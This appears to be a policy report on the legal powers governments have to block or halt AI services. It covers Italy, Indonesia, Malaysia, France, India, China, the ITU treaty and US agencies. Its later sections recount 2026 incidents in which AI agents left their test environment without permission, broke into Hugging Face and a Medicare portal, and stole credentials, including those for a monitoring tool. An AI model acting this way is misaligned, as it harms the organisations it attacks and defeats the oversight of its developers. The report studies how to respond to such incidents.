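A block works best when the company that runs the service carries it out. A website can estimate a visitor's location from their IP address, so a developer can turn away everyone who appears to be in Italy. Apple and Google can also remove an app from their Italian stores. That stops new downloads, but people who already have the app can usually keep using it.

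If the company refuses, officials have to turn to internet providers to block the service. Each provider runs a directory that converts a web address into the number of a server, and the provider can make the directory return nothing for a blocked site. Users can get around this in about a minute by switching to another company's directory. A provider can instead discard all traffic to the server's number, which is harder to avoid but may cut off unrelated websites that share the server. Some countries, especially China, also inspect traffic and drop whatever matches a blocked service. A virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through another country, defeats many of these methods.

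A block may also miss products that use the model indirectly. If a travel company in Madrid builds a chatbot on an American model, a customer in Milan can use that chatbot even when her internet provider has blocked the developer's site, because the company sends the request to the model from Spain. Blocking reduces ordinary use much more than deliberate misuse, because a teenager may give up when the app stops working, but a criminal who wants help breaking into hospitals will spend a few dollars on a VPN.

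Four blocks of AI services show how governments have used these methods.

| Service and country | Dates | Legal basis | Who decided | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | March 30 to April 28, 2023 | EU data-protection law | The data-protection authority's president, then its board | OpenAI met seven conditions |
| DeepSeek, Italy | From January 30, 2025 | EU data-protection law | The data-protection authority's board | Nothing so far |
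| Grok, Indonesia | January 10 to February 1, 2026 | A 2020 ministerial regulation on online services | The communications ministry | A written commitment from X |
| Grok, Malaysia | January 11 to late January 2026 | Probably the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | The communications regulator | New safeguards |

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has a four-member board. When the board can't meet in time, its president may issue an order alone, but it lapses unless the board ratifies it within 30 days. The president, Pasquale Stanzione, used this procedure against OpenAI on March 30, 2023, and the board ratified his order on April 8.

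The order relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. Garante Privacy (2023) found that OpenAI gave people no information about how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. It also found that ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes false. The Garante told OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy as soon as it received the order. Breaking the order could lead to fines and up to two years in prison.

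The order did not mention blocking a website, but a chatbot can hardly serve registered users without processing their data, and the European Audiovisual Observatory reported that OpenAI itself cut off users in Italy. The company asked for a meeting on April 3, held a video call with the board two days later and then requested an end to the restriction.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine requirements for OpenAI, and the board agreed to suspend its order once OpenAI had met seven of them. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data, let people object to that use, let them correct or erase false information about themselves, and ask users in Italy for their age. The other two, a plan for stricter age checks and a public information campaign, could wait until after the service returned. ChatGPT came back on April 28,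 29 days after Stanzione's order. The Cross-Border Data Forum, a group that studies cross-border access to data, counts the episode as a regulatory success because OpenAI changed its product within weeks.

None of these conditions concerned what ChatGPT could do. The Garante needs a breach of privacy law, which it can find in almost any chatbot that keeps accounts, and it has to lift its order once the company fixes the breach. After that, it could not use this power to keep a model offline, even if the model could design a pathogen.

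The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became very popular in January 2025. It asked the company for information on January 28. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had never entered the Italian market and that EU privacy law did not apply to it, although it had removed its app from Italian stores. On January 30 the full board ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

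The board found several breaches, including that DeepSeek stored users' data in China without the required safeguards and had not appointed a representative in the EU. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the website still worked that day for people who had already registered. The order was addressed only to DeepSeek and required nothing of internet providers.

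DeepSeek's website was still answering Italians more than ten months later. On December 10, 2025, Italy's competition authority, which was investigating whether the company properly warned users about false answers, asked the chatbot "how are you?" and got a reply. Six days later, the authority closed the investigation after DeepSeek promised to add warnings in Italian and show Italian terms of service to visitors with Italian IP addresses (AGCM, 2025). *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026), a South China Morning Post report carried by The Star, called this the first country-specific version of the chatbot. The competition authority had therefore accepted a plan to improve a service that another Italian authority had ordered to stop handling Italians' data.

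OpenAI and DeepSeek probably responded differently because OpenAI had more to lose in Europe. It had paying customers in Italy and had set up a subsidiary in Ireland six days before the order, so it had reason to stay on good terms with European regulators. DeepSeek's services were free, and it had no office outside China where anyone could collect a fine. An order to DeepSeek alone therefore had little force, though the Garante could have looked for a way to make Italian internet providers block the site.

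### What an Italian court decided

Nobody is known to have challenged either blocking order in court, but a court in Rome has ruled on the fine that followed the ChatGPT order. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for the same problems and required a six-month information campaign. OpenAI sued, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the entire decision on March 18, 2026.

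The judge, Damiana Colla, decided that the Garante was the wrong authority and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with its main European base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base on February 15, 2024, while the Garante's case was still open, so the Garante should have sent the case to Ireland. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that OpenAI had completed before that date. Colla rejected this because regulators would then have to decide what kind of breach they were dealing with before they knew which of them was in charge.

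The ruling limits what the Garante could do today, but it does not make the 2023 block unlawful, because Ireland's regulator had not yet recognized the subsidiary as OpenAI's European base when Stanzione signed the order. Against a company based in Ireland, the Garante would now normally have to rely on Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets a national authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. Colla mentioned that article as an exception but found that it did not apply to the fine. DeepSeek has no European base, so the Garante can still act against it directly. Italy therefore has more freedom to restrict companies with no European base, though they are less likely to obey.

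### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make fake sexual images of real people. Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs suspended access to Grok on January 10, and Malaysia's communications regulator did the same the next day. Ang (2026), in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*, reported that they were the first countries to do so.

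Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026) traces Indonesia's order to Article 9 of a 2020 ministerial regulation, which makes online services responsible for keeping prohibited content off their systems. The ministry had opened the matter only three days earlier. In Malaysia, the regulator normally asks internet providers to block sites under section 263 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which requires them to help prevent crimes, and it probably used the same section for Grok. The regulator also hired lawyers to start proceedings against X and xAI but did not specify what those would involve.

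Both countries lifted their blocks after receiving assurances from X. Malaysia restored access after nearly two weeks, once X confirmed it had added safeguards, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). Indonesia followed on February 1, after X Corp sent a written statement of its plans. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of monitoring online services, stressed in Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* that access remained conditional. That makes it easy for the ministry to act again if X breaks its promises.

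No court is known to have ruled on either block, and a case would barely have begun before access returned. In June 2020, however, an administrative court in Jakarta ruled that a much larger shutdown had been unlawful, in which the Indonesian government cut off the internet in Papua during protests in 2019.

These two orders are a closer precedent than Italy's for acting against a dangerous model, because the governments objected to what the system produced and restored access only after changes to it. But the orders depended on X wanting to return, and they never stopped Grok from running, so people in Thailand or Texas could have used it throughout.

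### France's block without a statute

France offers the best example of how a court treats a block that no statute authorizes. In May 2024 riots broke out in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, over a plan to change who could vote in local elections. Several people died, barricades closed many roads, and prisoners mutinied in the capital, Nouméa. On May 14 the prime minister, Gabriel Attal, decided to block TikTok in the territory, where users were spreading calls to violence. The territory's public telecoms office and others applied the block the next day, and Attal lifted it on May 29.

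The government also declared a state of emergency on May 15. France's 1955 state-of-emergency law lets the interior minister interrupt online services that incite or praise terrorism, but Attal did not claim that TikTok did either. He relied instead on "exceptional circumstances," a doctrine that French judges developed during the First World War. It lets officials exceed their normal legal powers when a grave crisis leaves them no lawful way to respond.

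Two civil-liberties groups, the Ligue des droits de l'homme and La Quadrature du Net, and three individuals challenged the decision. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled it on April 1, 2025, but accepted that a prime minister may sometimes block a social network without a statute. Conseil d'État's *In exceptional circumstances, the government may temporarily suspend access* sets out three conditions:

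1. The block must be essential for dealing with particularly serious events.
2. No technical measure that interferes less with people's rights can be available immediately.
3. The block may last only as long as officials need to find such a measure and put it in place.

Attal's order failed because of its length and scope. In Conseil d'État (2025), the judges accepted that he could have blocked TikTok for a fixed time while his officials looked for alternatives, such as working with the company to disable certain features. Instead, he blocked the whole service for as long as the unrest lasted, without making the block depend on whether a milder measure was possible.

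The judgment came 322 days after the order and 307 days after the block had ended. The claimants had asked an urgent-applications judge to suspend the block, but he refused on May 23, 2024. According to Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia*, he found that the claimants had not shown that the block had immediate and concrete effects on them, and other social networks and the press remained available. In *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia*, La Quadrature du Net complains that the judge also trusted the government's assurance that the block would end soon, and that TikTok did not return until more than 24 hours after the state of emergency ended. The government lost the case and paid €9,000 toward the claimants' costs, but it had already kept TikTok blocked for the two weeks it wanted.

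The most serious criticism is of the doctrine itself. The European Convention on Human Rights allows limits on free speech only if the law provides for them, and La Quadrature du Net argued that a doctrine made by judges does not meet that requirement. The Conseil d'État answered that its case law was well established, so people could foresee how the government might use it. That answer is weak, because a resident of Nouméa could not have looked up when the prime minister may block an app. heise online's *Without a law* points out that the judges explicitly justified an official exceeding his legal powers. In *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel-mill case, the US Supreme Court refused to let President Truman do something similar.

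A French prime minister could use the same doctrine against an AI system, and perhaps do more than block it. The Conseil d'État said the power covers "all measures" needed at the time, so it could support an order to a data center near Marseille or to the Paris-based developer Mistral. AI agents that were disabling hospitals would surely count as exceptional circumstances, since the judges mentioned threats to essential services, but a worrying test result probably would not. If the danger came from one feature of a chatbot, officials would have to find out quickly whether the developer could turn that feature off, and could block the whole chatbot only until they had an answer.

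### India's emergency blocking rules

Unlike France, which left this kind of power to its judges, India has put it in a statute. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act 2000 lets the central government order any government agency or "intermediary," such as an internet provider, a web host or an online marketplace, to block public access to information on any computer. Officials must consider a block necessary or expedient to protect India's sovereignty, defense, security or relations with friendly countries, to keep public order, or to prevent people from inciting certain serious crimes linked to those interests. The act defines "information" to include software, so a chatbot or a file of model weights could qualify. If an intermediary disobeys, those responsible risk up to seven years in prison.

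Under the blocking rules of 2009, the ordinary procedure gives the intermediary at least 48 hours to respond before a committee of officials considers the request. Rule 9 covers emergencies in which "no delay is acceptable." A designated officer reviews the request and makes a written recommendation, and the top civil servant in the electronics and IT ministry can order the block at once without hearing anyone. The designated officer must bring the request before the committee within 48 hours. The committee makes a recommendation, and the same civil servant decides whether to keep or revoke the block. All of these officials work for the government, so the committee's review is more a check on hasty orders than on the government's judgment.

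On June 29, 2020, two weeks after Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly battle on their border, India used Section 69A to block 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok and WeChat. It made the ban permanent the following January. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their Indian stores, internet providers cut off its traffic, and the company stopped serving Indian users. Section 69A would not have required a different procedure for a foreign chatbot.

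A company can challenge a blocking order in one of India's high courts. The Indian Supreme Court upheld Section 69A in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), partly because officials must record their reasons, which a judge can then examine. But Rule 16 keeps blocking requests and the action taken on them strictly confidential, so the people affected may struggle to learn the reasons. Twitter challenged a series of blocking orders in the Karnataka High Court, which dismissed the case about a year later, in June 2023, and ordered the company to pay 5 million rupees.

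India's Telecommunications Act 2023 adds a less targeted power. Under Section 20, the central government or a state government can suspend telecoms services or take temporary possession of a network in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. Rules issued in November 2024 require the government to publish each suspension order with its reasons, and limit each order to 15 days. A review committee must meet within five days of each order. In a January 2020 case about the long internet shutdown in Kashmir, the Supreme Court had already ruled that officials may not suspend the internet indefinitely and that courts can review their orders.

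The 2023 act defines telecommunication broadly, as the sending or receiving of messages whether or not computers process them on the way. Government lawyers might argue that a chatbot fits this definition, but the minister who took the bill through Parliament said internet apps would stay under the IT Act. Section 69A would be much better suited to blocking an AI service, because an order suspending telecoms in a city also cuts off communication with its ambulances.

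Section 69A covers only access "by the public," so the government would need another power to stop a company in Bengaluru from training a model in private.

### China's powers over networks and AI services

Separate laws let China's government restrict the country's networks, block foreign services and suspend domestic ones. Foreign chatbots are the easiest to block because the government already filters traffic at the border. Under Article 20 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, tells "relevant institutions" to take technical and other necessary measures against services from abroad that break Chinese rules.

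Under Article 21 of China's generative AI measures, officials first look to other statutes for a penalty when a provider breaks the rules. If those provide none, officials can warn the provider and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can, without declaring an emergency, order it to suspend the service. The measures do not apply to organizations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that a company uses only internally.

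The Cybersecurity Law allows much wider restrictions. Officials may restrict network communications in a particular area to protect national security and public order and deal with a major public-security incident, if the State Council, China's cabinet, decides or agrees. This provision was Article 58 when the law took effect in 2017 and became Article 60 on January 1, 2026, when amendments added two articles before it. One of the new articles provides for AI research support, better ethical rules and stronger safety supervision, but does not create a power to halt a system. Chinese officials cut off most of the internet in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots in July 2009, years before the Cybersecurity Law existed, so Article 60 may matter mainly because it states who must approve such restrictions.

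An order to stop a Chinese data center would fit better under the Emergency Response Law, which China revised in 2024. After an accident, a natural disaster or a public-health emergency, the government in charge can forbid or restrict the use of equipment and facilities and suspend business activities that might make the harm worse. After a public-security incident, it can control buildings, equipment and the supply of electricity in a given area. If officials classed an AI system's escape from its developer's control as an accident, the provisions on equipment and business activities would cover switching it off. These provisions are more explicit than the American power to allocate chips, which officials would have to argue includes a power to leave them idle.

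In February 2025 the Central Committee of China's Communist Party and the State Council published a new national emergency plan that includes AI security among the risks for officials to monitor, which most countries' general emergency plans do not. Such a plan assigns work to departments but gives them no new powers over companies, so officials would still act under the statutes.

Chinese law requires emergency measures to be proportionate, and a company can ask for an administrative review or sue the agency. A lawsuit does not normally suspend the order, and courts cannot hear challenges to "acts of state" such as defense and diplomacy. No Chinese court is known to have overturned an order to halt an AI service or restrict a network. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a developer would be more likely to comply at once and negotiate privately than to sue.

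China could halt a leading AI system at its source because DeepSeek and several other major developers have their staff and most of their computers there. Italy and Indonesia could not do this to ChatGPT or Grok.

### The treaty right to cut off telecommunications

A country that blocks a foreign AI service interferes with communications across a border. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, is a treaty that nearly every country has joined, and it provides for governments to do this in some cases. It was adopted in 1992, but the rule dates back to nineteenth-century telegraph treaties.

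Article 34 of the International Telecommunication Union's constitution lets a state stop a private telegram that appears dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. The state must tell the office that sent the telegram, unless doing so would itself appear to endanger security. The article also lets states cut off any other private telecommunications on the same grounds, without requiring notice. Questions that a customer in Jakarta sends to a model in California are private telecommunications in any ordinary sense.

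Article 35 goes further and lets a state suspend international telecoms services entirely, or only for certain routes or kinds of traffic. The state must immediately notify the other members through the ITU's secretary-general. Under Article 36, member states accept no responsibility toward users of international services, particularly for claims for damages, so a foreign developer's customers could not use the treaty to demand compensation.

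These articles give officials no domestic powers, since Article 34 allows a state to cut off communications only "in accordance with" its national law. They mainly protect a government from complaints that it broke its ITU obligations. Human-rights treaties still apply, and the claimants in the TikTok case relied on two of them. The ITU's rules cover communications, not computing, so they would let Singapore cut its connection to a server in Germany but not switch the server off.

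### Models that people can download, and agents that spread

Blocking a service does little to stop people from using a model whose weights are public. The Garante restricted DeepSeek's service in Italy, but DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models. An Italian university that had downloaded them could keep running them on its own machines. This would send no personal data to China, which would remove some of the Garante's objections. If the worry were that the model could help someone make a weapon, the order would not have addressed it.

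A government could order internet providers to block the sites where people download a model's weights. India's Section 69A would probably allow this, because it covers software stored on any computer, and Chinese officials could tell domestic platforms to delete the files. Such an order would be most useful in the first hours after a release, when few people have copies. It would also block researchers' access to thousands of harmless models, so a French court, for example, would ask whether officials could have blocked a single page instead.

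Agents that have spread to other people's machines are harder to block because they have no website to block. Blocking can still help if they depend on a model that runs elsewhere. Suppose agents have broken into computers in Jakarta and send each step of their work to a model on servers in California, whose owner won't cooperate. If Indonesian providers drop all traffic to those servers, the agents in Jakarta lose the model that directs them, although the software stays on the computers. The agents might already have a route through a third country, or find one before the block is complete.

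If the agents carry the model's weights with them, a national block can only cut connections between machines. Singapore could drop traffic from the German servers attacking its hospitals, and Article 34 would support this. But agents already inside the hospitals' network would not need a connection to Germany, and those in Germany could attack through a rented server in Singapore, whose traffic to the hospitals would not cross the border.

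## Who would decide, and how fast an order could take effect

Agents that can find a new route within minutes make the speed of an order as important as its legal basis. A halt goes through four stages:

1. Somebody notices that an AI system is dangerous.
2. An official with the power to act finds out.
3. The official decides on an order and serves it.
4. The addressee carries it out.

Emergency powers mostly shorten the third stage. Anthropic's models, for example, were offline less than five hours after the June letter arrived. But in two well-documented cases from 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' computers, and officials didn't learn who was responsible until the break-ins were over.

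### The attack on Hugging Face, date by date

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, with some of their safeguards switched off. OpenAI's technical report shows that its staff had warnings weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. On May 26 an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of a server they had crashed. OpenAI replaced the server and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

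The agents were back on the public internet the next day. On Saturday, July 11, they got one of Hugging Face's machines to reveal its passwords, and by Monday they had downloaded four private collections of code. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents went from their first foothold to administrator control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

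Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe.

On July 19 at 12:03 UTC, a new alert went off at OpenAI. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, and in those five and a half hours the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them, and the companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

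Officials would have had different options at each point.

| Date | Evidence | Possible order and addressee | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 to July 7 | Alerts inside OpenAI's research network | None with a good legal basis | Only OpenAI knew, and the known damage was to its own systems |
| July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face's records of an intruder | A warrant or court order to the cloud platforms the intruder was using | Somebody had to reach the FBI and a judge over a weekend |
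| July 16 | A public notice that AI agents had broken in | The same, or an IEEPA order to American hosts if the attack looked foreign | The attack had ended and nobody had identified the agents' owner |
| July 20 to 21 | OpenAI's finding that its own agents were probably responsible | A DPA order or an injunction against OpenAI | OpenAI had already stopped the tests |

Hugging Face may have had a better clue than its public notice suggested. On July 20 it told OpenAI that the address of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation. If investigators had seen that address a week earlier, they could have phoned OpenAI. It is unclear when Hugging Face noticed the address, or whether anyone there recognized what it was.

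Officials acting on early evidence can also send an order to the wrong party. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) describes how Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on July 27 and corrected it three days later. The correction said that an unknown third party, not the maintainers of the hacking test, had run the outside website that the agents used as a base. An official in a hurry might have served an order on the maintainers, who could not have stopped the agents.

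By July 21 officials knew to address any order to OpenAI, which still had models to shut down. OpenAI reported shutting down all work on the family of models involved by July 23. It stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives on July 25, and on July 29 it shut down one more version it had since found. A government order on July 21 might have halted the work two to four days sooner, but it could not have stopped a copy that OpenAI had not yet found. An internal model is probably slower to halt than a public one, because researchers may be using it in many separate experiments, while a public service can be cut off at one point.

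An order's more lasting benefit would have been control over the restart. OpenAI decided for itself when each kind of work could resume and with what safeguards, but an order could have required it to ask first.

### Three months to report a break-in

The Australian government learned even later about a break-in at a Medicare statistics portal. On June 18, American time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get data from one Australian health agency, so it broke into the portal instead and read public and non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patients' records.

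Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. The company then waited four more weeks. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anybody.

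At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, OpenAI emailed a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the security hole on September 15, rated the incident "low" in impact, told the Australian Signals Directorate at 5:26 p.m. and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. The offices of the prime minister and of the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, learned of the incident on September 19. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government wasn't confident it knew what OpenAI's agent had done until a technical briefing with the company on September 22.

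Under Australia's critical-infrastructure law, an order to a company needs authorization from the home affairs minister, Burke. OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the break-in, and Burke found out nine days later. By then he would have had little reason to order anything, because officials had no evidence of continuing access and a break-in at a statistics website would probably not have met the law's test of serious harm to the country.

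The government's AI specialists were also among the last to know. When a minister's aide asked on September 19 whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, the agency's head of cybersecurity said no and offered to "circle back with them next week." He had treated the incident as an ordinary security flaw, which was reasonable for fixing the website but less so for finding out whether the agent was still running elsewhere.

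Burke has since said that security holes are now exploited about 10 hours after they are detected, down from about two and a half years, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If so, an agency that reads its warnings once a day can easily miss the whole attack.

Kwon agreed at the inquiry that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email. A duty to report might help with that, but a power to halt a system would not. In September the government ordered a rapid review of how it handles such incidents, and on November 10 it accepted all 18 recommendations. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting," according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes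 that this creates no duty yet and sets no start date.

The review's findings have not been published, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the review timed each step. No government is known to have published an exercise that measured how long it would take to halt an AI system. The released Australian emails are probably the best public record of a government's response time, and they come from a case that officials considered minor.

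### Who decides in Washington

In the United States, the official who can sign an order to halt an AI system depends on which statute the government uses.

| Office | Its part in a halt | What it needs or lacks |
|---|---|---|
| President | Makes the declarations behind IEEPA and Section 706 | Must act personally before a department can use these powers |
| Commerce Department | Sends export letters and runs most of the DPA's priority system | Needs another department's written determination for a DPA order |
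| Defense Department | Makes that determination for military programs and places priority orders | Has no general power over civilian AI companies |
| Homeland Security | Makes the determination for infrastructure, and through CISA directs civilian federal agencies | Cannot use its cybersecurity powers to make a private company stop |
| Justice Department | Seeks warrants and injunctions | Needs a judge's agreement |
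| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models for the government, as part of the Commerce Department | Cannot give orders |

Members of Congress have tried to fill the gap at Homeland Security. A House bill from July 2026 would give the department "new power" to order shutdowns, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

White House staff coordinate this process. A White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed on the Hugging Face attack by July 23 and was monitoring it (*Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). Kratsios's office also holds most of the delegated Section 706 powers, but using them requires a presidential proclamation, and there is no sign that anyone considered one.

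The voluntary model review that Trump ordered on June 2 also involves several agencies, including the Treasury, the National Security Agency, CISA and the Defense Department. They had until August 1 to design it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The closing section of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not change any department's existing legal authority.

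Involving so many agencies takes time. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said that in June, Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its release. That is sensible before a release, but it would take too long if AI agents were already attacking hospitals. Somebody would have to decide in advance which of these approvals an emergency order could do without.

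### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI, which he prefers to call super intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

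The force does not appear to have any legal authority over AI companies. Trump's post, reprinted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), gives it the task of "coordinating" and mentions no power to issue orders. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of the force's charter, describes a panel that will review risks and recommend better responses "under existing authorities." Its report is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

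No statute would authorize a halt order that Clayton signed in the force's name, and a judge would probably strike it down, as the Supreme Court did with Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Trump could delegate some of his own statutory powers to Clayton by executive order, as earlier presidents did with the DPA, but he is not known to have done so. The force's leaders keep the powers of their regular jobs. Ferguson's commission, for example, can investigate and sue companies.

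The force may still influence whether anybody gives an order, since it reports directly to the president. Clayton's views suggest he would be cautious about a halt. In a television interview four days before his appointment, he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and said that existing kinds of law, such as consumer protection and product liability, could deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Those laws mostly apply after somebody has been hurt. The force could help more with the second stage of a halt, because its tasks include reviewing how agencies find out about AI-related hacks and failures.

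### Who can judge the evidence

An official deciding whether to halt a model needs someone who can tell a serious danger from a minor flaw, and CAISI, the federal AI-testing unit, is the obvious candidate. It tested GPT-5.6 before the public release, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments and that testing moved to a classified process. The Standing is a little-known outlet, so its report warrants caution. If the report is true, officials may have good evidence for a halt that the developer's customers, other researchers and most of Congress can't examine.

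Much of the evidence comes from companies with money at stake. Amazon, whose researchers' finding led to the June order, had reason not to exaggerate the problem because it had invested in Anthropic. But Amazon also sells access to AI models, and two weeks later Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon's Bedrock platform would offer OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which competes with Anthropic's models. There is no public evidence that this influenced Amazon's warning. An official should still ask about it and have someone independent repeat the test. A competent laboratory could probably do that in a day if the method was as simple as Anthropic claimed.

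After the Hugging Face attack, the evidence came from the developer. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, to examine how its agents behaved. Representative Greg Casar complained in a letter to OpenAI that these "hand-picked investigators" had six days of supervised access, did not see everything the models had written and could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. Their inquiry stopped at July 13, so it left out the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. On July 31, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were still asking the company for a briefing.

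METR and Redwood's work was useful, and few government teams could have done it faster. But the full record of what the agents did was on OpenAI's servers. An official who doubted the company's account would need a power to obtain that record, such as a subpoena or a DPA demand for information, before deciding whether to order a halt.

### Asking instead of ordering

The fastest way to stop an AI system is usually to call the developer and ask them to stop it, because the company can start before government lawyers have finished reviewing the law.

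On June 24, twelve days after the letter to Anthropic, Sam Altman told his staff that OpenAI would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, The Information reported. The request came from Kratsios's science office and the national cyber director's office, both part of the White House. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

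OpenAI agreed, and the limited release began on June 26 with about 20 partners. Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer." CAISI ran more tests and officials met the company. On July 7 a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had cleared OpenAI to go ahead, and GPT-5.6 was due to go on general sale on July 9. A White House official disputed that the government had approved anything, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide on their own releases.

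Officials have good reason to rely on requests. A request can cover systems that statutes hardly reach, such as a model used only by the developer's staff. Officials can revise it by phone as they learn more. A company that agrees is also more likely to explain its systems than one preparing a lawsuit. If the alarm proves false, everyone can return to normal within hours.

The weakness of a request is that the company can refuse, as Anthropic did in June. OpenAI had an easier choice because it only had to delay a product by about two weeks, not withdraw one the public was already using. It also knew what had just happened to Anthropic. The Brennan Center observes that developers seem free to override the government's concerns under the voluntary testing scheme, but know they could face legal and financial retaliation. Much of a request's force therefore comes from the binding powers behind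 it, including some that might not survive a court challenge.

A request also leaves nobody clearly responsible. Altman said officials were choosing his customers, while the White House said the decision was entirely OpenAI's. The government published no reasons, and a business that couldn't buy access had no order to challenge. OpenAI objected that the arrangement kept good tools from people who defend computer networks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who had defended the action against Anthropic, warned that restricting access to the best American models put the country's lead at risk (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

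The request may also have concerned the wrong use of the model. It dealt with who could get access to GPT-5.6, while OpenAI kept using the model in its own hacking tests with safeguards off. Agents running Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, took part in the attack on Hugging Face within days of the model's scheduled public release. A different, unreleased model did most of the damage, and officials had no known request in place about it.

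Officials should probably start with a request in almost any AI emergency, but they should have a draft order ready before they call so that they can serve it the same day if the company refuses. The company will guess that the draft exists, so its agreement will never be entirely voluntary.

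## Challenging a halt order in US courts

A developer that refuses a request and then receives a binding order will almost always obey the order first and then decide whether to sue. To undo the order, it must find a court with the power to hear the case, and it must show that officials broke the law. It must also persuade a judge to suspend the order early, because if the model stays offline for a year, the developer may have few customers left by the time it wins.

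### Which court, and how to get quick relief

Most suits against federal agencies begin in a trial court under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). The act lets people harmed by an agency's final decision ask a judge to set it aside as unlawful or arbitrary. It doesn't cover the president's own decisions, so a developer would normally sue the department that carries them out. Some statutes specify a different court. If the government excludes a company from its supply chain under a 2018 procurement law, the company must challenge the exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

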